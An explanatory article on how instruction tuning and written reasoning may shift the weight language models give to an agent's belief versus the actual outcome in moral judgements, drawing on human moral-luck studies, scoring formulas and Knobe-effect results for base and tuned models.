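# How post-training and step-by-step reasoning change the weight language models give to beliefs and outcomes in moral judgement

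## Belief, outcome and the stages of model training

Moral judgements about harm draw on what the person who acted believed and on what the act caused. Psychologists separate the two with a short story in which a woman, named Grace in Tsoi (2018), puts white powder in her friend's coffee. She thinks the powder is either sugar or poison, and it is in fact either sugar or poison. *Deconstructing intent to reconstruct morality* (Cushman, 2015) calls the four resulting cases intentional, attempted, accidental and benign. In *intentional harm*, Grace thinks the powder is poison and it is. In *attempted harm*, she thinks it is poison but it is sugar, so her friend is unharmed. In *accidental harm*, she thinks it is sugar but her friend swallows poison. In the *benign* case, she thinks it is sugar and she is right.

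The story was still in use in 2025, when *Means to an end*, an experiment on moral reasoning, adapted it from earlier research. In that version, two friends touring a chemical plant have coffee together, and a white powder lies on the counter nearby. Researchers now give stories of this kind to language models, and a model's verdict, like a person's, can depend on what Grace believes or on what happens to her friend.

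*Belief weight* is how much a verdict changes when the agent believes the act is harmful rather than harmless, with the outcome held fixed. *Outcome weight* is how much it changes when the act causes harm rather than no harm, with the agent's belief held fixed. It is an open question whether these weights shift as developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant and then train it to reason, or when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. No known experiment varies belief and outcome independently at every stage of training, with and without written reasoning, so the evidence comes from studies that each cover part of the question.

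### Three senses of "wrong"

Whether Grace acts wrongly in the accidental case depends on what "wrong" means. *Not knowing everything that matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, gives the philosopher Derek Parfit's definitions of several senses of the word. An act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense when it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, if the agent knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the *belief-relative* sense when it would be wrong if the agent's beliefs about those facts were true. It is wrong in the *evidence-relative* sense when it would be wrong if the agent believed what the available evidence gives decisive reasons to believe, and those beliefs were true.

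In a case of accidental harm, Grace stirs poison into a friend's coffee, believing it is sugar. Her act is wrong in the fact-relative sense, because it would plainly be wrong if she knew the powder was poison. It is not wrong in the belief-relative sense, because if her belief were true, she would be sweetening the drink. Both verdicts are reversed in a case of attempted harm, where she believes the powder is poison but it is actually sugar.

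| Case | Grace believes | The powder is | Fact-relative verdict | Belief-relative verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional harm | poison | poison | wrong | wrong |
| Attempted harm | poison | sugar | not wrong | wrong |
| Accidental harm | sugar | poison | wrong | not wrong |
| Benign act | sugar | sugar | not wrong | not wrong |

The table has no column for evidence-relative wrongness because it depends on details outside the four-case design. If Grace took the powder from a tin marked "sugar" in her friend's kitchen, the evidence supported her belief, and her accident is not wrong in the evidence-relative sense. If she took it from a jar with a hazard label that she never looked at, the evidence suggested poison, and her act is wrong in that sense even though her belief was just as innocent.

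Parfit wanted to keep all these senses because he thought people who use only some of them may disagree needlessly. Similarly, if a language model calls Grace's accident "wrong", a one-word answer is not enough to tell whether the model failed to account for her belief or used the word in its fact-relative sense.

### Moral luck

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) opens with two men who drink at a bar, drive home drunk and lose control of their cars on the same slick roads. Hal hits a tree, and Peter hits and kills a young girl. In Massachusetts, Hal could expect a $250 fine, while Peter faced between two and a half and fifteen years in prison. The men behaved alike and the outcomes differed only by chance, yet punishing them equally seems wrong, because a $250 fine is too little for a girl's death and years in prison are too much for a damaged tree.

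Philosophers call this *moral luck*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) says it occurs when we can correctly judge someone morally even though a significant part of what we judge depends on factors beyond that person's control. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel set out the problem in a pair of articles in the 1970s. It is a conflict between the *Control Principle*, which holds that people are open to moral assessment only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control, and everyday verdicts like those on Hal and Peter, which seem to break the principle all the time. But the entry also notes a natural line of reasoning on which, if we adhere to the principle, we cannot morally assess anyone for anything.

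The coffee story involves *resultant luck*, which is luck in how things turn out. The agent's belief is innocent in both the accidental and benign cases and malicious in both the intentional and attempted cases, but within each pair the result differs. An *outcome effect* is a difference in judgement between two agents who have the same belief and conduct but different results. Anyone who applied the Control Principle strictly to resultant luck would show no outcome effect, and so an outcome weight of zero, but few people judge that way in every case.

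### How people weigh belief and outcome

Adults weigh an agent's belief more heavily than the result when they judge whether an act is permissible, as Tsoi reports of the coffee design. But the balance depends on the question. In his 2008 experiments, Cushman varied belief, desire and consequence independently. In one story Jenny, a student in a sculpture class, welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The versions differ in whether she thinks the heat will burn her partner's hand, whether she wants it to, and whether the hand burns or the partner happens to let go in time. There were eight such settings with eight combinations each, making 64 stories. Each participant read eight stories and answered one kind of question on a seven-point scale, with 160 people for each question. Cushman then calculated how much of the variation in average ratings within a setting came from each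 factor.

| Question | Belief | Desire | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the behaviour? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does the agent deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Interactions and statistical error account for the rest. Belief is the largest single factor in every row. The outcome hardly matters to judgements of wrongness and permissibility, but it accounts for about a fifth of the variation in blame and punishment. In a recent review, *Mental states*, Kupfer et al. (2026) likewise conclude that people privilege mental states when they judge wrongness. They add that people may also reason backwards from an outcome to what the agent must have had in mind, so that a bad outcome affects how they judge the belief itself.

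The factors in Cushman's data had mostly additive effects, meaning that the effect of one depended little on the others. Attribution theory, an older tradition, treats causing harm as a precondition for blame, so a malicious act that harms nobody should earn none, and belief should matter a great deal when harm occurs but very little when it does not. Cushman found that belief had just as much influence whether or not harm occurred, and that participants blamed people who tried to cause harm and failed.

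He proposed that two processes produce the pattern. One starts from a harmful result and traces it to the person who caused it. The other starts from an act and examines the mental states behind it. Judgements of wrongness depend almost wholly on the second process, whereas judgements of blame and punishment depend on both. When the two processes conflict, they compete to determine the verdict.

The best support for the two-process account comes from a further experiment, in which Cushman changed the stories where Jenny does no harm. Her partner still lets go in time, but then picks up a different piece of hot metal and gets burned anyway. Jenny's belief, desire and conduct are unchanged, and she still causes no harm. Yet participants blamed and punished agents markedly less when the harm had an independent cause than when there was no harm. On the two-process account, a burn makes people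 look for its cause, and they blame Jenny less because she didn't cause it. Without a burn, they have no cause to look for and give her malice their full attention. Whether the agent had caused the harm explained 56% of the variation in blame in this experiment, but only 6% of the variation in wrongness. A theory in which a single process combines cause and intention has trouble explaining why an unrelated injury would reduce blame for someone who meant to do harm.

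Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013), in *The development of intent-based moral judgment*, looked for the same two processes in children aged four to eight. Intent first came to matter in the children's judgements of naughtiness, and then constrained their judgements of punishment. Their judgements of accidental and attempted harm also changed differently with age. In clinical studies reviewed in the article, people with autism spectrum disorder judged accidental harm more harshly than a comparison group did, but judged attempted harm no differently. People with damage to one part of the prefrontal cortex judged attempted harm less harshly, but accidental harm no differently. Brain imaging has also found signs of conflict when people judge accidents, but not when they judge failed attempts.

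These distinctions affect how to interpret results from language models, because a judge can become more lenient on accidents without becoming more lenient on attempts. A single score for "use of intentions", averaged over both, would obscure that change.

### Judging one case or two

Each of Cushman's participants met each setting only once, so none of them compared two people who differed only in luck. Kneer and Machery made that comparison in *No luck for moral luck* (2019). In their story, a mother fills a bath, tells her two-year-old son to stand beside it, and leaves for five minutes to answer the telephone, believing that he will wait. In one version the mother, Anna, returns to find her son dead in the water, while in the other, Beth finds hers standing where she left him. One group of 196 people judged either Anna or Beth, and another group of 95 judged both mothers.

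The effect sizes below are Cohen's *d*, the difference between two average ratings in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Judgement | Outcome effect, separate judges | Outcome effect, same judges | Same judges who rated both mothers alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) | 96% |
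| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

Every outcome effect is smaller when the same people see both cases, but the margins of error around the two sets of effect sizes overlap. The last column is firmer evidence, because it shows that nearly nine in ten people gave Anna and Beth identical ratings for wrongness and for blame. The results were similar for a second story, about a toymaker who fails to test his paint for lead. Of the 320 people who judged both the lucky and the unlucky toymaker, 89% gave them the same rating for wrongness, 83% for blame and 55% for punishment.

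Kneer and Machery conclude that there is hardly a puzzle of moral luck to solve for wrongness and blame, since most people reject the supposed intuition once they can compare the cases. They regard the larger effect of outcome when different people judge each case as a performance error, arising because people who know of the bad result see the unlucky agent as more negligent. These conclusions are open to doubt, because participants always read the tragic story first and may have wanted to look even-handed when rating two mothers side by side. Still, more than a third of them gave the mothers different ratings for punishment, so they were not just repeating one answer. The stories also concern careless agents, so the result may not carry over to blameless accidents, such as the one in which Grace had every reason to trust the sugar tin.

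In both research programmes, outcomes affected judgements of punishment more than judgements of wrongness. The results differ on blame, which was about as sensitive to outcomes as punishment in Cushman's data but closer to wrongness in Kneer and Machery's. Wording may explain the difference, since Cushman asked how much "blame" the agent deserved, while Kneer and Machery asked how "blameworthy" she was. If such a small change in wording can alter how much weight people give to outcomes, studies of language models that use different questions are not directly comparable either. The same applies to studies that differ in format, because a model that receives one story per conversation is like the participants who judged only one ending, while a model that receives both endings in one prompt can compare them, as other participants could.

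### Actual and expected outcomes

Outcome weight is the weight a moral judgement gives to what actually happened. Many tests of moral judgement instead concern what an agent *expects* to happen, and the two are easily confused. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone at a switch can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. *The Neural Basis of Moral Judgement for Self and for Others* (Jiang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2022) describes the "utilitarian" choice in such dilemmas as killing or harming an innocent person to save more people, and the non-utilitarian choice as taking no action and letting some people die.

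The person at the trolley switch knows both results in advance, so her beliefs always match the outcome. A model's recommendation to divert the trolley therefore shows that it will accept one expected death to prevent five, but not how much weight it gives to actual outcomes. A judge who cares only about beliefs can give the utilitarian answer every time, because the agent believes that the diversion will save four lives on balance. Measuring outcome weight requires a case where the outcome differs from what the agent expects. For example, she might divert the trolley and kill one man when the five had already climbed off the track without her seeing. A judge who condemns her more than an agent who really did save five is responding to the actual outcome.

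Suppose Grace thinks there is a probability $p$ that the powder is poison, the available evidence supports a probability $q$, and poison would do harm $H$. She expects harm $pH$, she ought to expect $qH$, and the harm that occurs is either $H$ or zero. In the accidental case with the trustworthy tin, $p$ and $q$ are both close to zero and the actual harm is $H$. Kneer and Machery similarly distinguish *ex ante* probability, assessed as of the moment of action, from *ex post* probability, which takes the result into account. Ethics and criminal law generally define negligence by *ex ante* probability.

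Even the coffee story does not isolate the outcome perfectly, because changing the powder from sugar to poison also turns Grace's belief from true to false. Kneer and Machery mention a rival account, from Young and colleagues, in which people judge unlucky agents harshly mainly because those agents believed something false, regardless of the harm that followed. They set it aside for their own stories because it applies only when the agent has a clear belief about the result, as Grace does in the coffee story. One remedy is to add a fifth version, in which Grace mistakes poison for sugar but her friend knocks the cup over before drinking. Grace's belief is false in both this version and the ordinary accident, so only the harm differs.

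### The stages of training

Developers build a language model in stages, and each stage could in principle change how it weighs Grace's belief against her friend's death.

Developers begin with a *base model*, which they train only to predict text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. This process doesn't reward good moral verdicts. If the coffee story ends with "On a scale from 1 to 7, Grace deserves blame of", a base model continues as similar passages tend to continue, drawing on whatever mixture of opinion its training text contains. That mixture may now include answers from earlier chat assistants, which have spread across the web, so a recent base model may have some of an assistant's habits.

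*Post-training* is all the training that comes after pretraining. In *instruction tuning*, developers show the model many requests paired with suitable answers, so that it learns to answer a question, where a base model might continue the text with more questions. In *preference training*, people or other models compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A common method fits a separate reward model to these choices, then uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to make highly rated answers more likely. Other methods train the model directly on the pairs. The model that usually results from these steps is called an *instruction-tuned model*. Human preferences influence the model most openly at this stage. If raters prefer answers that excuse honest mistakes, the model may come to judge accidents less harshly. It may also stop giving firm verdicts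 at all if raters prefer cautious answers.

A *reasoning model* has been trained with reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning before it answers. Much of this training uses mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check the final answer and reward the model for getting it right. The question of how much Grace is to blame has no agreed answer for a program to check against. Unless developers also reward the model's reasoning about moral or safety questions, any change in its moral verdicts is a side effect of training on other tasks.

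The reasoning text is called a *chain of thought*. An ordinary instruction-tuned model can produce one without special training when a user adds "think step by step" to a question, which is known as a *prompted* chain of thought. A reasoning model is trained to write one by default. Some models also have a *thinking mode*, a setting that turns the written reasoning on or off without changing the weights.

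The comparisons that researchers can make with these models change different things.

| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and its instruction-tuned version | the weights, and often the form of the question | the original text training |
| Instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model built from it | the weights, and usually the presence of written reasoning | the earlier training |
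| Direct answer and prompted chain of thought | the prompt and the text before the answer | the weights |
| Thinking mode off and on | the text before the answer | the weights |

Only the comparisons in the bottom two rows separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of training. Prompting does this less cleanly, because the instruction to think may itself suggest that the question is hard. The table omits comparisons between reasoning and non-reasoning models from different companies, since almost everything about the two models may differ. A reasoning model with thinking turned off still has the weight changes from its reasoning training, so it is not equivalent to the model before that training.

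## How belief weight and outcome weight are measured

Four blame ratings, one for each version of the coffee story, are enough to calculate both weights. The ratings are $N$ for the benign case, $A$ for accidental harm, $T$ for attempted harm and $I$ for intentional harm. Belief weight, $B$, is an average over the two outcomes, and outcome weight, $O$, is an average over the two beliefs.

$$B=\tfrac12\,[(T-N)+(I-A)] \qquad\qquad O=\tfrac12\,[(A-N)+(I-T)]$$

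The *interaction*, $X=(I-A)-(T-N)$, is zero when a harmful belief adds the same amount of blame whether or not anyone gets hurt. The *belief share*, $S=B/(B+O)$, is 1 for a judge who responds only to belief and 0 for one who responds only to outcomes.

An invented model rates blame from 0 to 10 and gives the four cases 1, 3, 5 and 7. A harmful belief adds 4 points whatever the outcome, so $B=4$. Actual harm adds 2 points whatever Grace believed, so $O=2$, and the share is 4/6, or 0.67. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens when this model changes in one respect at a time.

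| Change to the model | $N$ | $A$ | $T$ | $I$ | $B$ | $O$ | $X$ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| One point harsher on everything | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Half the answers random | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Harsher on accidents only | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 3 | −2 | 0.50 |
| Softer on attempts only | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 | +2 | 0.50 |
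| No blame added for accidents | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 1 | +2 | 0.83 |

Adding a point to every rating makes the model harsher but doesn't change the differences between ratings, so both weights stay the same. Random answers shrink both weights. If half the model's answers are unrelated to the story and spread evenly from 0 to 10, those answers average 5. Every mean rating then moves halfway towards 5 and both weights halve, but the share stays at 0.67. This matters for comparisons across training, because a base model may answer erratically where its instruction-tuned version answers reliably. Training could then double $B$ just by making the answers less random, even if the model's concern for belief hasn't changed.

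Harsher verdicts on accidents and softer verdicts on attempts produce the same $B$, the same $O$ and the same share. Only the interaction tells the two models apart. The reason is that $B+O=I-N$ and $B-O=T-A$, which gives

$$S=\frac12+\frac{T-A}{2\,(I-N)}.$$

The share depends on the gap between a model's ratings of attempts and accidents, relative to the gap between its ratings of the mildest and harshest cases. If a study reports only the share, readers can't tell whether the rating of attempts or of accidents changed.

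The share also becomes unstable when $B$ and $O$ are both near zero, because $I-N$ is then near zero too and dividing by it magnifies tiny differences. Ratings of 4.0, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.1 give a share of 1. Swapping the middle two gives a share of 0, although the ratings barely differ in either case. For the same amount of noise, halving the differences roughly doubles the share's margin of error. If one of the weights is negative, the share can fall outside 0 to 1. The share is worth reporting only when $I-N$ is well above its own margin of error.

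In a balanced design, the variance that a factor explains grows with the square of its effect, so percentages of variance, like those from Cushman's 2008 experiments, cannot be read directly as belief shares. Cushman's figures for blame imply a belief weight about 1.5 times the outcome weight, which is a belief share of roughly 0.60. His figures for wrongness imply a belief share of roughly 0.82.

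### Leniency, caution and consistency

*Leniency* is lower blame overall. It lowers the average of the four ratings but does not change the share unless some ratings reach the bottom of the scale. *Selective leniency* is lower blame for accidental harm only. It lowers $A$ and raises the share, as in the last row of the table. Training a model to be kinder could produce either one, and both would lower the average blame score.

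*Caution* is a tendency to withhold a verdict, refuse to choose or favour inaction. Researchers need to count it separately because a refusal leaves no rating to average. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 whether an agent had intended a bad outcome. The models often gave a neutral answer or the lowest possible rating, and researchers have to decide how to score such answers. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) describes an earlier method for choices between two actions, which leaves out refusals and assigns a probability of one half if a scenario yields no valid answer. A model that never answers therefore gets the same score as one that chooses each action equally often.

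Scoring refusals as the midpoint can also distort the belief share. Suppose the invented model refuses half the time when the friend dies but never when she lives, and the researcher records each refusal as a 5. The accidental rating rises from 3 to 4, the intentional rating falls from 7 to 6, and the share drops from 0.67 to 0.60, even though the ratings the model gives when it answers haven't changed. Reporting a separate refusal rate for each of the four cases would show the problem.

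*Consistency* means giving the same verdict when only morally irrelevant features of the question change, such as names or the order of the answer options. Researchers measure it by how much the rating for one case varies across such changes. A model can be consistent with a share of 0.2 or 0.9, so more consistent verdicts after training are not evidence that the balance between belief and outcome has changed.

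### Which question, and how many cases

A model's belief share, like a person's, may differ across judgements of wrongness, blame and punishment. Researchers can ask about each in a separate conversation so that one answer does not affect the next.

How closely two models agree can depend on the question. Fränken and colleagues asked people and models to rate two statements about each story, one that the action was morally permissible and one that the agent intended the negative outcome. Across stories, GPT-4's ratings correlated with Claude's at 0.63 for permissibility but only 0.30 for intention. A higher permissibility rating means less blame, so permissibility ratings have to be reversed before they go into the formulas.

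People remember the first case they judge, so Kneer and Machery needed separate groups for single and paired judgements. A model without a memory feature carries nothing from one conversation to the next, so the same model can judge single cases in some conversations and compare pairs in others, with each version in a pair coming first half the time. The single-case result is closer to what a user gets when asking about one real event, while the paired result is closer to what the model endorses when the role of luck is obvious.

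Fränken and colleagues treated repeated answers as "simulated participants". They set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to 1.0 and collected 20 answers per prompt from GPT-4 and five from Claude. Repeating a prompt makes the average for that story more precise, but it does not show whether the result applies to other stories, so adding scenarios is usually more useful than collecting more answers.

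### Getting a verdict from a base model

Because base models may not answer a direct question, researchers often give them a text to complete, as Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser (2025) note in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*. If the text ends "On a scale from 0 to 9, Grace deserves blame of", the model assigns a probability $p(r)$ to each digit $r$, and the rating is the weighted average

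$$\hat r=\frac{\sum_r r\,p(r)}{\sum_r p(r)}.$$

The scale stops at 9 because some models produce "10" as two tokens, a 1 followed by a 0, so the probability of a 1 would combine ratings of 1 and 10. Studies also need to report the sum in the denominator, because if the ten digits together have a probability of only 2%, the rating describes only the rare cases in which the model would answer with a number.

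*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* reports that Santurkar and colleagues used this approach in 2023 to recover models' opinions on survey questions. It also cites Hu and Levy's finding that probabilities can reveal judgements that models do not reliably state when asked in words. A base model measured by its probabilities and an instruction-tuned model measured by its written answers might therefore differ even if training had not changed their judgement. The probabilities also depend on how the options are labelled and ordered, so the 2026 paper averages over several prompt templates and over reversed option orders to reduce this effect.

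Written reasoning complicates the method further because the probability of each digit depends on the reasoning before it, which may differ each time the model answers. A fair comparison of thinking on and off therefore needs many sampled answers in both settings.

Another way to get a base model to answer is a *few-shot* prompt, which places a few solved examples before the real question. The examples show the model the format, but it may also copy their content. If every accident in the examples is excused, the model may judge Grace leniently just to continue the pattern. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), Saxena, Janzen and Maaß gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small instruction-tuned model from Meta, solved examples about what characters know. Its accuracy at predicting what a character would do rose from 28.9% to 66.0%, but its accuracy at judging whether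 a character had acted reasonably fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. Examples can therefore improve a model's predictions while worsening the judgements that researchers want to study. Researchers can limit this problem by using the same examples at every training stage and covering all four cases equally.

Instruction-tuned models are trained on prompts in a *chat template*, which marks where the user's and the assistant's turns begin. Plain text without these markers may put such a model at a disadvantage, but adding them means that a comparison with a base model changes both the format and the training. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 21 instruction-tuned models both ways on stories about where a character thinks an object is. The models averaged 59.4% accuracy with plain completion and 62% with a question inside the template, and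 the best models did not improve, so the format made little difference on this task. No such result exists for ratings of blame, where a template might also make a model's answers more cautious.

### Memorised stories and generated ones

The coffee story and the ratings people gave it have been in print for years. A model that had memorised those ratings could show the same belief share as people without weighing belief or outcome. Researchers have met this problem with tests of *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report that GPT-4 matched people on published false-belief tasks, but critics suspected the tasks were in its training data. On newly written tasks, GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people. The new tasks may also have been harder, so memorisation might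 not explain the whole gap.

One remedy is to generate fresh stories from a fixed plan. Fränken and colleagues built a set of moral dilemmas called *OffTheRails* in this way. They began with a *causal graph*, a diagram of how an action leads to a good result and to a harm. The graph has three switches:

- The harm is either a means to the good result or a side effect of it.
- The harm either depends on the agent or would happen anyway.
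- The agent either acts or fails to stop someone else from acting.

GPT-4 then filled in the details for each scenario. In one, an architect named Noor can renovate a park, which means closing it to residents for a while. In the versions where the harm is inevitable, a city construction mandate would close the park anyway. Finally, the researchers joined the sentences into eight versions of each of the 50 scenarios, making 400 test items.

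Generated stories have their own faults. For the first version of the set, described in *Off The Rails* (Fränken, Khawaja and colleagues, 2023), two of the researchers checked every scenario and found that about 90% had the intended structure. But the harms ranged from demolishing a historic building to killing a child. Severity strongly affected how permissible people found an act, while the causal switches had no clear effect. For the 2024 version, the researchers matched mild harms with mild benefits, confirmed the match with 80 raters and used only the mild stories in the main experiment. People then judged an act less permissible when the harm was a means or was avoidable, though the effects were small. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 showed a similar pattern.

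OffTheRails does not measure belief weight against outcome weight, because its agents know what harm their choices involve. Its method would work for the four-case design if the graph had one variable for what the agent believes and another for what happens. For example, a nurse might believe a bag holds saline or poison, and it might actually hold either. The possible harm would have to be equally severe in all four versions of a scenario.

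A model can still recognise a familiar plot when the wording is new. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found reasoning in which models identified a story as a classic false-belief test. A model could also recognise the coffee design and give the answer psychologists expect.

### Checking that the model followed the story

In two of the four cases, Grace is wrong about the powder. A model that misses this will seem to judge by outcomes even if it judges mainly by beliefs. Suppose the invented model sometimes rates these cases as if Grace knew what the powder was. It then rates the accident 7, as intentional harm, and the failed attempt 1, as a benign act. If it makes this mistake a quarter of the time, its average rating rises from 3 to 4 for accidents and falls from 5 to 4 for attempts. Both weights become 3, and the share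 drops from 0.67 to 0.50.

More generally, if a model misreads a fraction $m$ of such stories in this way, the measured share is $(1-m)S$, where $S$ is the share it would show with perfect comprehension. Misreading therefore lowers the share towards zero, whereas random answers do not change it. As a result, better comprehension can be mistaken for a change in moral outlook. If training cut the invented model's misreading rate from 40% to 10%, its measured share would rise from 0.40 to 0.60 with no change in how the model weighs what it has understood.

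Many open models misread stories about false beliefs. In those that Trott and colleagues used, David stores some wine in the garage, Marta moves it to the fridge, and the model completes a sentence about where David thinks the wine is. David sees the move in some versions but not in others. Only 14 of 41 base and instruction-tuned models reliably responded to what David knew. Average accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best models reached 74.5%, compared with about 82.7% for people. Larger models did better, but instruction tuning made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for size and the amount of training text. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal representations of belief become more reliable with both size and instruction tuning. Researchers therefore cannot assume that comprehension stays constant across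 the training stages they compare.

Trott and colleagues also found that the word "thinks" itself suggests a false belief. Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief to David after reading "David thinks the wine is in the" than after "David looks for the wine in the". The sentence "Grace thinks it is sugar" may similarly suggest that it isn't sugar, even in the benign case. Some versions of the story can avoid this by describing only the label on the tin.

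The leading commercial models do much better on the standard stories. De Haan and colleagues tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 mini, and Claude with thinking on and off. All scored full marks on the basic false-belief story. The researchers then wrote 14 new items based on small alterations that had made earlier models fail. Claude earned full marks on ten with thinking on, but on only four with it off. In one item, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, but corrected itself when the researchers asked why.

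Almost every model failed four of the altered items, with or without thinking. In one, a boy leaves a flower on top of a chest, and someone moves it while he is at school. Claude called the story a classic false-belief task and answered that he would look on the chest. The researchers marked this wrong, presumably because he would see the flower in its new place as he came in. They think the difference from the classic task is obvious only to someone who can picture the scene. With so few items, the scores are rough at best, but they show that a model can pass a standard story and still fail a close variant.

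Some of these errors have little to do with beliefs. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test by Ullman in which a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often still answered that the person in the story would expect chocolate. Pi and colleagues later found that stating the physical facts, such as that a person can see into a transparent bag, removed many of these errors. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports that scores on longer stories also rose substantially when a separate program kept track of events. A comprehension check should therefore ask what the powder really is as well as what Grace thinks it is.

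A model may correctly identify what a person knows but not use that when it predicts or judges what the person does. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 two-sentence stories in which someone lacks a key fact. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers asked models whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and whether it was reasonable of her to pay. GPT-4o mini answered 93.0% of the knowledge questions correctly, but only 40.6% of the behaviour questions and 22.3% of the reasonableness questions. GPT-5, the newest of the 21 models tested, was over 95% accurate on knowledge but at least 30 percentage points worse on behaviour.

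A score of 22.3% is far below the 50% that guessing would give, so the model was usually calling Mary's purchase unreasonable because of mould she could not have seen. This looks like a heavy outcome weight, but it could also be a failure to apply the information the model has about Mary, or a use of "reasonable" in the fact-relative sense. The behaviour question helps to separate these explanations, because no moral view justifies predicting that Mary will report mould she is unaware of. The coffee story could be checked in the same way, by asking whether Grace will warn her friend before the friend drinks. If a model correctly predicts that Grace won't and still blames her heavily for the accident, its verdict is much better evidence of outcome weight.

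The checks belong in separate conversations from the verdict, because asking about Grace's belief can also remind the model of it. When Saxena and colleagues reminded Llama-3.1-8B what the character knew, its accuracy at predicting behaviour rose from 28.9% to 63.2%.

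## Base and instruction-tuned models on whether harm was intended

No published experiment appears to have tested both a base model and its instruction-tuned counterpart on all four versions of the coffee story. The closest indirect evidence comes from one group of researchers who asked six models questions about intention before and after tuning.

### The Knobe effect before and after tuning

In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about the chairman of a company's board whose decision has a side effect, which is harmful in one version and helpful in the other. People were more likely to call the side effect intentional when it was harmful. This *Knobe effect* is a problem for any theory in which people first settle what an agent intended and only then judge the agent, because the moral quality of the side effect already influences what they think the agent intended.

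*Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) describes an early attempt to repeat the survey with GPT-3.5. The model gave the chairman the highest degree of praise in 516 of 520 runs when the side effect was helpful, and the highest degree of blame in every run when it was harmful. The answers were so uniform that the planned statistical analysis no longer worked. A single story with answers at the end of the scale is also a poor way to compare two versions of a model, because there is little room for one to respond more strongly than the other.

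Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, used more stories and a finer scale. They took 80 short scenarios from an earlier psychology study, 40 with a bad side effect and 40 with a good one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing but not caring that it will kill babies. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether Bill intentionally caused the deaths. The researchers collected 283 ratings of each scenario from each model, to match the number of participants in the earlier study. They varied the temperature at random between 0.85 and 1.15 to imitate some of the variety in human answers. They measured the Knobe effect as the average rating for bad side effects minus the average for good ones.

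| Model | Base, bad effect | Base, good effect | Base gap | Tuned, bad effect | Tuned, good effect | Tuned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.63 | 3.68 | −0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.56 | 3.65 | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
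| Gemma-2-27B | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

The gap was at most about half a point in every base model and at least 1.6 points in every tuned one. The increase was statistically significant in all six comparisons. But the tests treat the 283 runs like 283 people, so they show that the result would hold with more runs on the same 80 scenarios, not that it would hold for new scenarios.

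For comparison, people in another study gave average ratings of 7.62 for bad side effects and 4.47 for good ones, a gap of 3.15. Only 22 people took part, and they rated 20 of the 80 scenarios. Raimondi and colleagues treat the figure as a rough reference point. They also suggest that language models often amplify human biases, but in their data only the two larger Gemma models have a wider gap than people do. The gap for the tuned Llama and Mistral models is about half the human one.

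How each company trains its models seems to affect the gap more than model size does. The gap grows with size among the tuned Gemma models, but the smallest Gemma has nearly twice the gap of a Llama model four times as large. The table can't show whether the difference between companies comes from pretraining or tuning.

### Higher ratings and a wider gap

In both models, tuning raised intentionality ratings for bad and good side effects alike, and this general rise was larger than the increase in the gap between them (the Knobe effect). In Llama-3.1-8B, the rating rose by 2.56 points for bad side effects and 1.20 for good ones, an average rise of 1.88, and the gap widened by 1.36. In Mistral-7B, ratings rose by an average of about 3.6 points and the gap widened by 1.61.

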